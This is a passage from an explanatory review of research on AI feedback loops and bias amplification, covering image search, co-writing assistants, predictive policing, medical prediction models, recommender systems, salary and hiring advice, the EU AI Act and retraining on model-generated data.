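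Pictures seem to have more influence than words. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared the two on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). Across 685 occupations, the average was 0.08 in the census, 0.15 in Google's pictures, which exaggerate the share of men, and 0 in the text of Google News. A probable reason is that a sentence such as "The doctor administered the test" needn't mention the doctor's gender, but a photograph of a doctor nearly always shows it.

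In an experiment with 423 people, some searched Google Images for descriptions of jobs, some searched Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things. Everyone then rated how male or female they thought each job was. The Google Images group gave ratings further from neutral, by 0.06 on average. They rated the job of model −0.62 on average, compared with −0.32 for the Google News group. The Google News group's ratings differed from the control group's by only 0.001.

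That null result is somewhat reassuring about chatbots, which mostly produce text, but it may not carry over completely. A news article can leave gender out, whereas a chatbot writing a story about a doctor usually has to give the doctor a name. When participants found text that described a man or a woman, their ratings were stronger than the text group's average, though still weaker than those of people who had uploaded a picture of a man or a woman (0.35 against 0.41). An earlier experiment by Kay (2015), cited in *Representativeness and face-ism*, likewise found that pictures had a modest effect, with image results shifting people's estimates of the share of men and women in an occupation by about 7%.

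Pictures can weaken an expectation as well as strengthen it. For *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for "person" in the main local language of 37 countries, then repeated the search three months later in 52. Countries with more gender inequality tended to have more men in the results. Men made up about 90% of the people pictured in Hungary and Turkey, about half in Iceland and Finland, and about 30% in Belgium.

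They then showed 130 Americans pictures of people in four jobs that few Americans know: chandler (candle maker), draper (cloth seller), peruker (wig maker) and lapidary (gem cutter). For some of these jobs, nine in ten of the people pictured were men, as in Hungary, and for others half were, as in Iceland. Before seeing the pictures, participants mostly guessed that a man was more likely to do such a job. The mostly male pictures did not significantly change that guess. After the balanced pictures, most guesses (58%) favoured a woman, compared with 31% after the mostly male ones. When asked to choose between a man and a woman applying for the job, participants also chose the woman more often after the balanced pictures.

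In a second experiment, with 137 people, the mostly male pictures did make participants expect men more strongly, and sets in which seven in ten pictures showed women made them expect women. Participants saw each set only once and answered immediately, and the job applicants were imaginary. Participants also knew almost nothing about the jobs beforehand, and expectations are easiest to change when people know little. Ten pictures may change someone's idea of an unfamiliar job such as wig maker, but they probably wouldn't change their idea of a nurse, because most people have met nurses.

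### Learning a bias from an AI system

The pictures in those experiments came from a search engine, but image generators now make similar pictures on request. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of them showed white men. In the United States, only 44% of financial managers are men of any race.

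To find out what people take from these pictures, they repeatedly showed participants six faces, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants then looked at the generated photographs, three at a time for a second and a half, and made the same kind of choice again. A control group looked at fractals (abstract patterns) instead. The table shows how often each group chose each kind of face.

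| Face chosen | Before generated pictures | After generated pictures | Before fractals | After fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32% | 38% | 28% | 27% |
| White woman | 15% | 14% | 16% | 15% |
| Asian man | 15% | 15% | 12% | 11% |
| Asian woman | 20% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Black man | 7% | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| Black woman | 11% | 10% | 15% | 17% |

The generated pictures raised the share of choices that went to white men by six percentage points. The experiment had only 100 participants, and the two groups already differed by four points before seeing anything. The increase was still significantly larger than the change in the control group, and Glickman and Sharot got the same result when they repeated the experiment with a slightly different task.

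Glickman and Sharot also traced a single bias from people into a neural network and from there to other people. They showed 50 participants groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a network on all 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time when shown new groups of faces. This is bias amplification in the strict sense, because the researchers could compare the network's answers with its training data.

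The network exaggerated because people's answers were erratic. They were right only 63% of the time, so the faces were a poor guide to what someone would answer. When answers are hard to predict, a network makes fewer errors by leaning towards the more common one. Glickman and Sharot checked this with two further sets of labels, both with 53% "more sad". The network overused "more sad" by just three percentage points when the labels were otherwise correct, but gave that answer every time when they were otherwise random.

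Another 50 people then did the task with the network trained on the earlier participants' answers. For each group of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. In practice rounds without the network, they had answered "more sad" 50% of the time. By the last of six blocks with it, 61% of their first answers were "more sad". They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned to judge the faces as it did rather than copying it.

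Glickman and Sharot ran the same chain with people in place of the network. Participants who had watched the original answers answered "more sad" 55% of the time, not reliably more than 53%, and the people who then saw these participants' answers did not become more biased. In two further versions, the researchers lied about whether the answers came from a person or an AI system.

| Actual source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" answers, first to last block | Changed their answer when the source disagreed |
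|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 51% to 61% | 33% |
| AI | Person | 51% to 55% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49% to 55% | 32% |
| People | Person | No reliable change (average 51%) | 11% |

When a source disagreed with them, participants deferred to it about a third of the time if they thought it was an AI system, whether or not it was one. The bias they learned over time depended on the source's answers as well as on how the source was labelled. The AI system's answers were more one-sided and less erratic than people's, which made the pattern easier to learn.

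The researchers didn't train a new network on the answers of people who had worked with the first one, so the experiment didn't complete the feedback loop it is often said to show. The task also made it easy for a machine to influence people, who had half a second to look, no way of checking their answers and little reason to care how sad the faces were. The original participants' bias had mostly disappeared by itself after the first block, so the network passed on a mistake that they were already correcting.

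People also learn from accurate systems. In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. After working with a system that was always right, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. After working with one that overestimated by 25 points, they overestimated by 2.7 points, up from 0.6 at the start. Longer sessions with a single system roughly doubled both effects. Participants thought the accurate system had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them equally.

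Whether the AI label matters probably depends on the task. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) asked 122 Spanish speakers to rate statements about men and women. Half were stereotypes that Google's autocomplete had suggested, such as "Men suppress their feelings", and half were factual statements that people had written. On average, participants were neutral about the stereotypes and agreed with the factual statements. Telling them that some of the statements came from AI made no difference to how much they agreed. People may trust a computer to count dots or average faces without thinking that it has special knowledge about men. The study didn't measure whether reading the stereotypes changed anyone's beliefs.

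### Writing with a model's suggestions

Many people now write with a model that suggests the next words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. These participants' posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

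*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) also reports that biased suggestions changed people's views, based on two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Scientific American reports that participants mostly didn't notice that the suggestions were biased or that their own views had moved, and that warning them before or after they wrote didn't help.

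*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People who write alone search their memories for something to say, but when they see a model's suggestions, they judge and develop its ideas and put less effort into finding their own. AI help may also affect readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how it changes readers' impressions of a writer and the writer's views.

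Stereotypes differ from opinions about standardised testing. Many people have hardly thought about testing, but they have been learning who becomes a doctor since childhood. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) asked 414 people to write short stories in English, some with single-word predictions like those on a phone keyboard. Within a story, the predictions either always followed stereotypes or always went against them, for example by suggesting "she" for a doctor.

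Predictions that went against the stereotype led people to write more stories that broke it in at least some scenarios. But writers overrode these predictions much more often than stereotyped ones. In stories about a president, predictions of a woman reduced the number of male presidents, but men still outnumbered women. Baumler and Daumé found no scenario in which most stories broke the stereotype. The results were less clear for personality traits, such as whether a man or a woman was untrustworthy.

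Baumler and Daumé regard this as the most that better predictions alone could achieve, because no company is likely to sell a keyboard that always contradicts stereotypes. A model that treated men and women equally would probably change less. The results also suggest that most of the stereotyping comes from the writers. A biased keyboard may help sustain it, but fixing the keyboard wouldn't remove it. The experiment measured only what people wrote, so it can't show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

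Models can also reduce bias in people's decisions, sometimes even when the models are biased themselves. Baumler and Daumé describe an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which people guessed someone's occupation from a short biography. When people had suggestions from a gender-biased neural network, their decisions were less biased than those of either the people or the network alone. When the suggestions came from a simpler model that only counted words, their decisions were more biased. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a model's recommendations narrowed the gap between how often child-welfare screeners selected Black and white children's cases for investigation. Finding out whether a model makes decisions more or less biased therefore requires testing it together with the people who use it.

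### How long the effects last

Most of these researchers asked their questions within minutes, but in their 2024 experiment Guilbeault and colleagues tested people again after three days. They used a reaction-time test of how readily people link men with science and women with the liberal arts. The people who had searched for images still showed a stronger link than the control group, while those who had searched for text did not. The researchers call these results only suggestive, because scores on the test had varied more between their studies than people's direct ratings had.

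At least one effect disappeared quickly. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, people decided how much to bid on rental houses with advice from a biased AI system. When the system explained its advice, their bids became more biased against Black hosts, but the added bias stopped once they no longer had the advice. Glickman and Sharot didn't test whether their participants still judged faces as sad too often the next day, and they say this needs further research.

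Nearly all of these experiments also measured judgements rather than behaviour towards another person. Participants estimated ages, rated jobs and answered surveys. The closest they came to treating someone differently was choosing between two applicants for an imaginary job. The interviewers in the 1974 experiment changed an applicant's performance by sitting further away and ending the interview early. Nobody has yet shown that people would act similarly after looking at Stable Diffusion's images of financial managers.

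An effect that fades within a day could still matter if people see the same kind of pictures every day. Short experiments are poorly suited to detecting this because the control group has seen those pictures too. Guilbeault and colleagues had some people look up jobs and others look up guitars, but both groups had already seen years of young women and older men online. The difference between the groups therefore measures the effect of one more session. Any effect of the earlier years would be part of the 2.2-year gap that the control group already had, along with what its members had learned from films, families and work.

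## How recommendations and selection decisions produce their own evidence

The people in those experiments looked at pictures or text and then gave an opinion. Other AI systems help decide who gets a job interview, which patients get treatment and where police officers go. The organisations that use them judge these decisions by their results, and often retrain the systems on those results.

The results of a decision can mislead in two ways, as with the imagined school software that suggested which parent to call. The decision may change only what gets recorded, as when police find most crime where they patrol most. Or it may change the outcome itself, as when patients die because a forecast led doctors to stop treating them. Better records would show the police where crime actually happens, but they wouldn't help the hospital, because its records are already accurate.

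### Police patrols

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) worked out where PredPol, a program that forecasts the next day's crime, would have sent police in Oakland, California. The program adapts an earthquake model, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for the same area, just as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. It uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. The company said that leaving out race removed the risk of civil rights violations (The Markup, 2021).

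Nobody has a complete list of Oakland's drug crimes, so Lum and Isaac estimated one by combining a national survey of drug use with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. When Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for 2011, it flagged the same neighbourhoods. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

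So far the program has only inherited a bias from its data. Its forecasts did not affect the records, so there is no feedback loop yet. To create one, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the program sent them, and added those extra crimes to the program's data. The program then estimated with increasing confidence that most crime happened in the places it had already flagged.

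The 20% was an assumption, and nobody could check it in Oakland because the police there turned the software down, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. The Markup reports that such software has had few independent reviews because the companies haven't published their raw data. Another objection was that PredPol learns from crime reports rather than arrests. Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the department's crime reports. Still, drug offences suit the argument particularly well because the police mostly find them where they look for them. People who buy drugs don't report it, whereas people whose cars are stolen usually call the police.

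In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues use an urn to explain why forecasts can diverge from actual crime rates. In their model, a town has two areas, A and B, and one police officer. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, he or she adds another ball of that colour to the urn.

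Suppose that the two areas have equal crime and that the urn starts with one ball of each colour. On the first day the officer draws red, finds a crime in A and adds a red ball. The chance of patrolling A the next day is now two in three. If the officer goes there again and finds another crime, the chance rises to three in four. The records then list three crimes in A and one in B, although the officer hasn't been to B. The share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on luck, and from this starting point every level is equally likely. An officer who chose between the areas by tossing a coin each morning would have found that they had equal crime.

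If one area has even slightly more crime, the officer in the urn model will eventually go there almost every day. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B. An officer patrolling in proportion to crime would visit B on 52% of days, but in the urn model B's share of visits tends towards 100%.

But this can take a long time. If we ignore chance and the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, B's share of the patrols will be about 56% after five years and 61% after more than sixty. Over any realistic period, luck in the early draws would matter more than the one-point difference in crime.

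The loop ran faster in a simulation of the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents. Ensign and colleagues started the urn with 609 balls for the first area and 379 for the second, and removed 1% of the balls each day to imitate PredPol's limited memory. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 57% of the patrols, but its share converged on 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

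Reports from residents weaken this effect, because people can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and police discoveries count equally, the formula for the simple urn gives the busier area about 60% of the patrols, slightly above the correct 57%. This assumes that residents of both areas report crime equally reliably. PredPol's algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

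As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a share of the crimes police discover in each area, equal to that area's share of patrols. Suppose an officer spends 900 days in area A and 100 in area B, and finds a crime one day in ten in each. That produces 90 records from A and 10 from B. The department drops 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, leaving nine from each, which correctly reflects the areas' equal crime rates.

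In simulations, this correction brought both the urn and PredPol's algorithm close to the correct shares, although PredPol's forecasts remained noisy. A department could apply it without changing the software. But the method assumes that an hour of patrol uncovers the same fraction of crime everywhere. If officers search more people per hour in A, the corrected records will still exaggerate A's crime. The correction also can't undo the effects of the extra patrols on the people who live there. For example, someone with an arrest record may find it harder to get a job, and if that leads to more crime, the forecast will have increased actual crime as well as recorded crime.

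### Medical predictions

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) examines this second kind of change. Its main example is hypothetical but medically realistic. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the doctors decide to reserve it for the patients who are likely to live longest. Researchers use the hospital's records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they stop getting radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours are also the ones that respond to it, so the hospital now treats only the patients who don't benefit.

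Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. A common measure of the model's accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A model that guessed at random would score 0.5.

| | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
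| Hospital follows the model | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die under the new policy, yet the model appears to perform better than before. It predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse, and they do much worse without treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that whether a rise in the AUC is a bad sign depends on which patients get the treatment and on what the hospital did before.

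| Patients who get treatment under the model | Treatment before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

For example, doctors may give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people when a model predicts they have a high risk of a heart attack. If the drugs work, those people have fewer heart attacks and become harder to tell apart from everyone else, so the model's AUC falls. A hospital that dropped the model because its accuracy had declined would lose a tool that had saved lives.

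Another common check is calibration. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% do survive. The radiotherapy model would fail this check, because it forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if it makes no difference to patients, either because treatment stays the same or because it changes only where treatment has no effect. Every model that changes outcomes will therefore fail the check, including those that help patients. If the hospital retrains the model, the new version will correctly predict 20% survival. It will then be performatively stable, and its accuracy will not show that more of these patients used to survive.

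Predictions about a social group can also be self-fulfilling. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that if a hospital has treated one group of patients badly in the past, an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for that group. Doctors who ration treatment by predicted outcome will then treat those patients less, and the results will confirm the prediction. The doctors need not hold a stereotype about the group, although they may well form one from the figures.

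These results come from a mathematical proof and simulations, without patient data. The proof covers a simple case, with a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. In some simulations, the AUC rose by more than 0.1 while patients got worse care. Doctors use some real forecasts in the way the example describes. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for instance, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that probably wouldn't help them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues do not show that using the score has harmed anyone.

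To test whether such a model does harm, they recommend a trial that gives it to a random selection of care-givers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other care-givers' patients. Comparing survival before and after the model's introduction is less reliable, because other things may also have changed. They also note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI has focused on predictive performance, though in the radiotherapy example patients' deaths improve that measure.

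### Recommended videos, products and jobs

Fybish and Susnjak list product recommendations among the areas where feedback loops are common. Recommender systems choose the videos, products or job adverts that each person sees. They learn largely from clicks, and people can click only on what they see.

Suppose the women on a job site are equally interested in nursing and engineering, and click on one in ten adverts for either. Because of its older data, the site shows each woman 90 nursing adverts and 10 engineering adverts. She clicks on nine nursing adverts and one engineering advert. A system that measures preference by counting clicks will estimate that women prefer nursing by nine to one, and will show them even fewer engineering jobs. The same feedback occurs in the urn model of policing, where patrols take the place of adverts and recorded crimes take the place of clicks.

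Dividing the clicks by the number of adverts shown would reveal that women click on 10% of both. But that doesn't work for adverts the site never shows to women. The click rate can also mislead if the site shows engineering jobs only to women who have already searched for them, because those women's interests aren't typical.

A more reliable remedy is to fill a few advert slots at random and estimate people's interests from clicks on those adverts. If a site shows a hundred adverts to each of a million users and picks one in fifty at random, it will collect two million random showings, but each user will see only two random adverts. Alternatively, the site can give every advert at least a small chance of appearing and weight clicks more heavily on adverts it rarely shows. Ensign and colleagues describe the same method for policing, where a crime counts for less if police visit the area more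 often.

Showing adverts at random, like calling parents at random for a month, measures only how people respond now. If years of nursing adverts have led some women to train as nurses, their clicks will accurately reflect a preference that the site helped create. To detect this, the site would have to show a randomly chosen group of new users an unbiased mix of jobs for years, then compare their careers with those of other users.

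### Career and salary advice

A chatbot that gives career advice may affect what people ask for, even though it doesn't decide who gets a job. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) tested this in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* with 86,000 questions about negotiating a job offer. The invented candidates for a given job had the same qualifications and differed only in gender and, in some questions, age.

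The first 6,000 questions were open-ended and stated the candidate's gender. They were modelled on what professionals had asked an AI negotiation coach. On average, the recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men. The advice on standard benefits such as health insurance was much the same for both, but 80% of the suggestions to ask for childcare support went to women, and 89% of those about working with clients went to men.

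The other 80,000 questions went to Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. This time only first names and pronouns indicated gender. All four models recommended higher salaries for men, but the gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude, so the average of $5,820 isn't very informative. The models also gave men a wider salary range to negotiate within.

Each model then ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate for. No candidate had mentioned children or a wish for flexible hours, yet the odds of a higher ranking for remote or hybrid work were 2.3 times as high for women as for men, and the gap for parental leave was nearly as large. The models ranked company shares, help with relocation and severance pay higher for men. Born and colleagues had also asked 500 American adults which of these terms they associated with a breadwinner and which with a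 caregiver. The gender differences in the models' rankings correlated strongly with those associations (0.71).

Born and colleagues acknowledge that some women would welcome this advice. The salary targets are harder to defend. A model may have learned correctly that women earn less on average, but a woman who asks for less because the model gave her a lower target helps to maintain that pay gap.

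Ethnicity and migration status also affect the advice. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 what salary someone should request for a junior or senior job in Denver, in fields such as law and medicine. They repeated each question 30 times and compared the answers for pairs of users, such as a man and a woman or a migrant and a refugee. Of 400 pairs, 111 got significantly different advice, whereas chance would produce about 20 at the conventional 5% threshold. The models often recommended substantially less for women than for men, and gave lower figures to people of colour and Hispanic people. Expatriates tended to get higher figures and refugees lower ones.

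Sorokovikova and colleagues also asked models to mark users' answers to test questions. Where the marks differed significantly by gender, the models accepted women's answers, including wrong ones, more often than men's. This leniency could hold back a student who relies on a chatbot to find her mistakes. Telling a model that it was a man, a woman or a member of some ethnic group barely changed its own score on the same kind of test. A developer who checked only the model's own scores would have missed both the biased marking and the biased salary advice.

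In these tests, the questions contained an explicit clue about the user. Chatbots with memory may have stored a user's gender or background from earlier conversations, so people could get different advice without mentioning either in their question.

Neither team followed anyone who took the advice. If women did ask for less money and more flexibility, employers might conclude that women care less about pay, and later models might learn the same thing from the resulting salaries. Born and colleagues say that showing any such effect would require evidence about people's behaviour over time.

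### Hiring recommendations

An experiment by Wilson and colleagues provides more direct evidence that people follow biased hiring recommendations. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that 528 people screened résumés with a simulated AI system that favoured applicants of certain races, and that they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026), apparently describing the same experiment, adds that people without AI help chose applicants from the different groups at equal rates. The 90% is a maximum, and the participants were not choosing their own future colleagues, but the comparison suggests that the bias came from the system rather than the people.

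A real company that hires someone unsuitable will probably find out, but it won't find out if it rejects someone good, because it has no record of how that person would have performed. Ensign and colleagues mention hiring as another case in which a system gets feedback only on the people it selects. The company therefore tends to discover its mistakes in a group's favour but not its mistakes against the group. Hiring a few borderline applicants at random would reveal some of the mistakes it misses, unless the applicants had already been discouraged from training, as in Coate and Loury's model.

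An applicant whom one biased manager turns down can try another company, but that helps less if both companies use the same software. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers, but did not decide whether the claims are true. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use this software. When most large employers buy from one supplier, Coate and Loury's assumption that all employers share a single belief becomes more realistic.

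Some researchers expect biases like these to grow with every round of retraining. Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society*, model them like compound interest, with each new system amplifying the bias in the data the last one produced. They give the example of a sentencing system that recommends longer prison terms for one group. The longer terms make it harder to return to ordinary life, so more members of the group reoffend, and the next system learns from those offences.

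The sentencing story is plausible, but the formula assumes the growth it is meant to explain. Bohdal and colleagues cite evidence that a model can exaggerate the bias in its training data, but this doesn't show that the next model will exaggerate it again by the same factor. In Hardt's basic model, for example, a groundless difference between groups shrinks at each retraining unless the feedback is very strong.

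None of these studies documented the full loop, in which a real decision changes a real outcome and that outcome enters a system's training data. Lum and Isaac simulated the data's return to the system, as did Ensign and colleagues, and van Amsterdam and colleagues derived the change in outcomes mathematically. Wilson and colleagues observed people acting on recommendations, and the studies of salary advice examined only the advice. The French supermarket study is still better evidence that expectations affect performance at work, although those expectations came from managers, not software.

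### The European Union's rule on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to guard against these loops. Article 15(4) covers "high-risk" systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into service", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The high-risk category includes software for recruiting and evaluating workers. Developers must remove the risk that a system's biased outputs will affect what it later takes in, or make that risk as small as they can. They must also take suitable steps against any such "feedback loops" that do occur.

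The rule doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, it postponed the rule to 2 August 2028. The rule will apply to systems already on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

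The same regulation makes it easier to look for bias. An employer can't tell whether its software disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing applicants' ethnicity, which European privacy law makes difficult to record. The regulation now allows more developers and users of AI systems to process such data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", though it doesn't require them to.

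Article 15's rule on feedback loops covers systems that continue to learn, so it fits the policing example better than the medical one. A program that retrains every night on the latest crime records clearly qualifies. The hospital trains the radiotherapy model only once, so the rule would not cover it even though it shortens patients' lives. A general chatbot that advises women to ask for lower salaries probably isn't a high-risk system. Article 15 does require every high-risk system to be appropriately accurate, whether or not it continues to learn, but the radiotherapy model could meet that requirement more easily after it had harmed patients.

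## How model outputs return as training data

A chatbot that no longer learns falls outside Article 15's rule on feedback loops, but its answers can still become training data for a later model. People publish text and pictures that a model made, developers collect them along with other web content, and the next model trains on the mixture. This process, which computer scientists call data feedback, can strengthen a stereotype without changing what anyone believes or does.

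*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) explains the process with a program that tags photographs. Developers train the first version on photos that people tagged by hand. Some users then let the program tag their new photos, others keep tagging by hand, and both groups post the results online. To make a newer version, the developers collect photos from the web again and retrain the program. Unless someone has marked the automatic tags, the developers can't tell them from the human ones, so the new version learns from both.

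### How choosing the likelier answer enlarges a skew

In one of their examples, the photos show women who work in healthcare. Twice as many are nurses as doctors, but nothing in the photos indicates which are which. Suppose people have tagged 200 as nurses and 100 as doctors. A program that makes as few mistakes as possible will tag every new photo "nurse", because that is right two times out of three. After it tags another 300, the collection has 500 photos tagged "nurse" and 100 tagged "doctor". The ratio has grown from 2:1 to 5:1, although the women in the new photos have the same mix of jobs as before.

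The program could instead tag a random two-thirds of the new photos as nurses and the rest as doctors. The collection would then hold 400 nurses and 200 doctors, which is still two to one. But a program that guesses this way is right only 56% of the time, against 67% for one that always answers "nurse". Developers who go by accuracy alone will choose the program that enlarges the skew. (The network that Glickman and Sharot trained on people's judgements of faces exaggerated their bias for much the same reason.)

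Taori and Hashimoto call a training method "consistently calibrated" if the models it produces are about as biased as their training data. The calibration error is the difference between the models' bias and the data's. In the hospital example, by contrast, "calibrated" meant that a model's forecasts matched what happened to patients.

A calibrated model doesn't amplify a stereotype, but it can still slow the stereotype's decline, as feedback did in Hardt's basic model. Suppose half the women in new photos are now doctors, and people who tag their own photos get this right. The developers train each version only on the latest photos, nine-tenths of which the previous version tagged in the proportions it had learned. After ten rounds, 56% of the tags will still be "nurse". Without the automatic tags, the share would have fallen to 50% in the first round.

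### How far the bias can grow

Let people add m new examples in each round and the model add k, and let δ be the calibration error. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's bias will never differ from the bias in the original human data by more than

(m + k)/m × δ

Let x be the model's extra bias after many rounds. Only the model's examples carry this bias, so new data carry x × k/(m + k) on average. Training on them adds at most δ. The extra bias therefore stops growing, at the latest, when x = x × k/(m + k) + δ, and solving for x gives the formula.

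If people and the model each supply half of the new examples, the limit is twice the calibration error. If the model supplies 90%, the limit is ten times the error. For a training method that exaggerates by 2 percentage points, these limits are 4 and 20 extra points. If people supply none of the new examples, the formula sets no limit.

The theorem assumes that the calibration error doesn't grow with the dataset, which the two researchers consider reasonable in most cases. It also assumes that the model doesn't change the examples people produce themselves. That may be true of photo tags, which probably don't affect what people photograph. It is less plausible for writing, because people who write with a biased assistant can adopt its bias, as can people who look at pictures from a biased generator.

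The theorem doesn't cover that case, but the calculation is easy to extend. If people's new examples carry half of the model's extra bias, the limit doubles, to four times the calibration error with equal shares and twenty times with 90% model data. If they carry all of it, there is again no limit. The experiments on writing and pictures suggest that the true fraction is above zero, but they don't show how large it is.

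### What happened when researchers repeated the training

Taori and Hashimoto tried the procedure on three kinds of data. The effect was mildest on a set of small pictures, half of them of dogs. Even when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, its share of "dog" answers rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. Its accuracy improved because the dataset was growing, so a developer watching accuracy would have had no reason to stop.

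The results for gender were different. From a set of pictures of activities such as cooking, the researchers selected the activities in which people had tagged 60% to 80% of the subjects as female. People tagged about 70% of these subjects as female on average, but the first model did so 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this figure reached 97% when the model supplied 80% of new tags, and 95% when it supplied half. For activities with mostly male tags, the share of male tags rose in the same way. Most of the increase came from training the first model, before any feedback, which left little room for a further rise.

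The third test used GPT-2, an early language model, to finish sentences. The researchers compared two ways of choosing words. Beam search looks for the most likely continuation, and nucleus sampling picks at random from the more likely words. To measure repetitiveness, they counted quotation marks, which tended to be more common in repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number per passage rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search and from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling. The beam-search figure exceeded the limit they had calculated, probably because the theorem's conditions didn't hold for that method.

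Toxic language, however, became less common with beam search. About 23% of the original passages were toxic, but only 14.5% of the first model's output was, and feedback reduced this to 11.5%. Data feedback can therefore make a trait less common if models produce it less often than people do. Likewise, if post-training led a chatbot to write about female engineers more often than people do, its published output would make the next training set less stereotyped.

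Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, also found effects in both directions. They took 2.8 million captioned pictures and replaced 20%, 40% and eventually all of them with pictures Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions. They then trained a new model on each version to match pictures with captions. As the share of generated pictures rose, the gap in the model's accuracy grew between age groups and shrank between men and women. A gap between lighter and darker skin tones didn't change. About half of the comparisons showed no clear trend.

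Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for this result. The first is that the original collection was already very skewed, with about ten times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned ones in its test portion, so adding generated pictures with a similar skew changed little. The second is that Stable Diffusion tended to blur faces, which gave the new model less information about gender. This second reason applies less to better generators, which draw clearer faces. The experiment tests only one pass through the feedback loop, because they made a single replacement and didn't feed the new models' output back in. They also used less than a hundredth of the data used to train the original version of their model.

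### Fairness collapse

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) is the most direct test of how repeated feedback affects gender stereotypes in language models. A small model first trained on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. In each of five rounds, it then wrote new biographies and trained on them. In the "seeded" version, the model completed human-written biographies from their first few words, so about half of the text was still human. In the "few-shot" version, it saw three human-written biographies as examples and wrote a whole new one.

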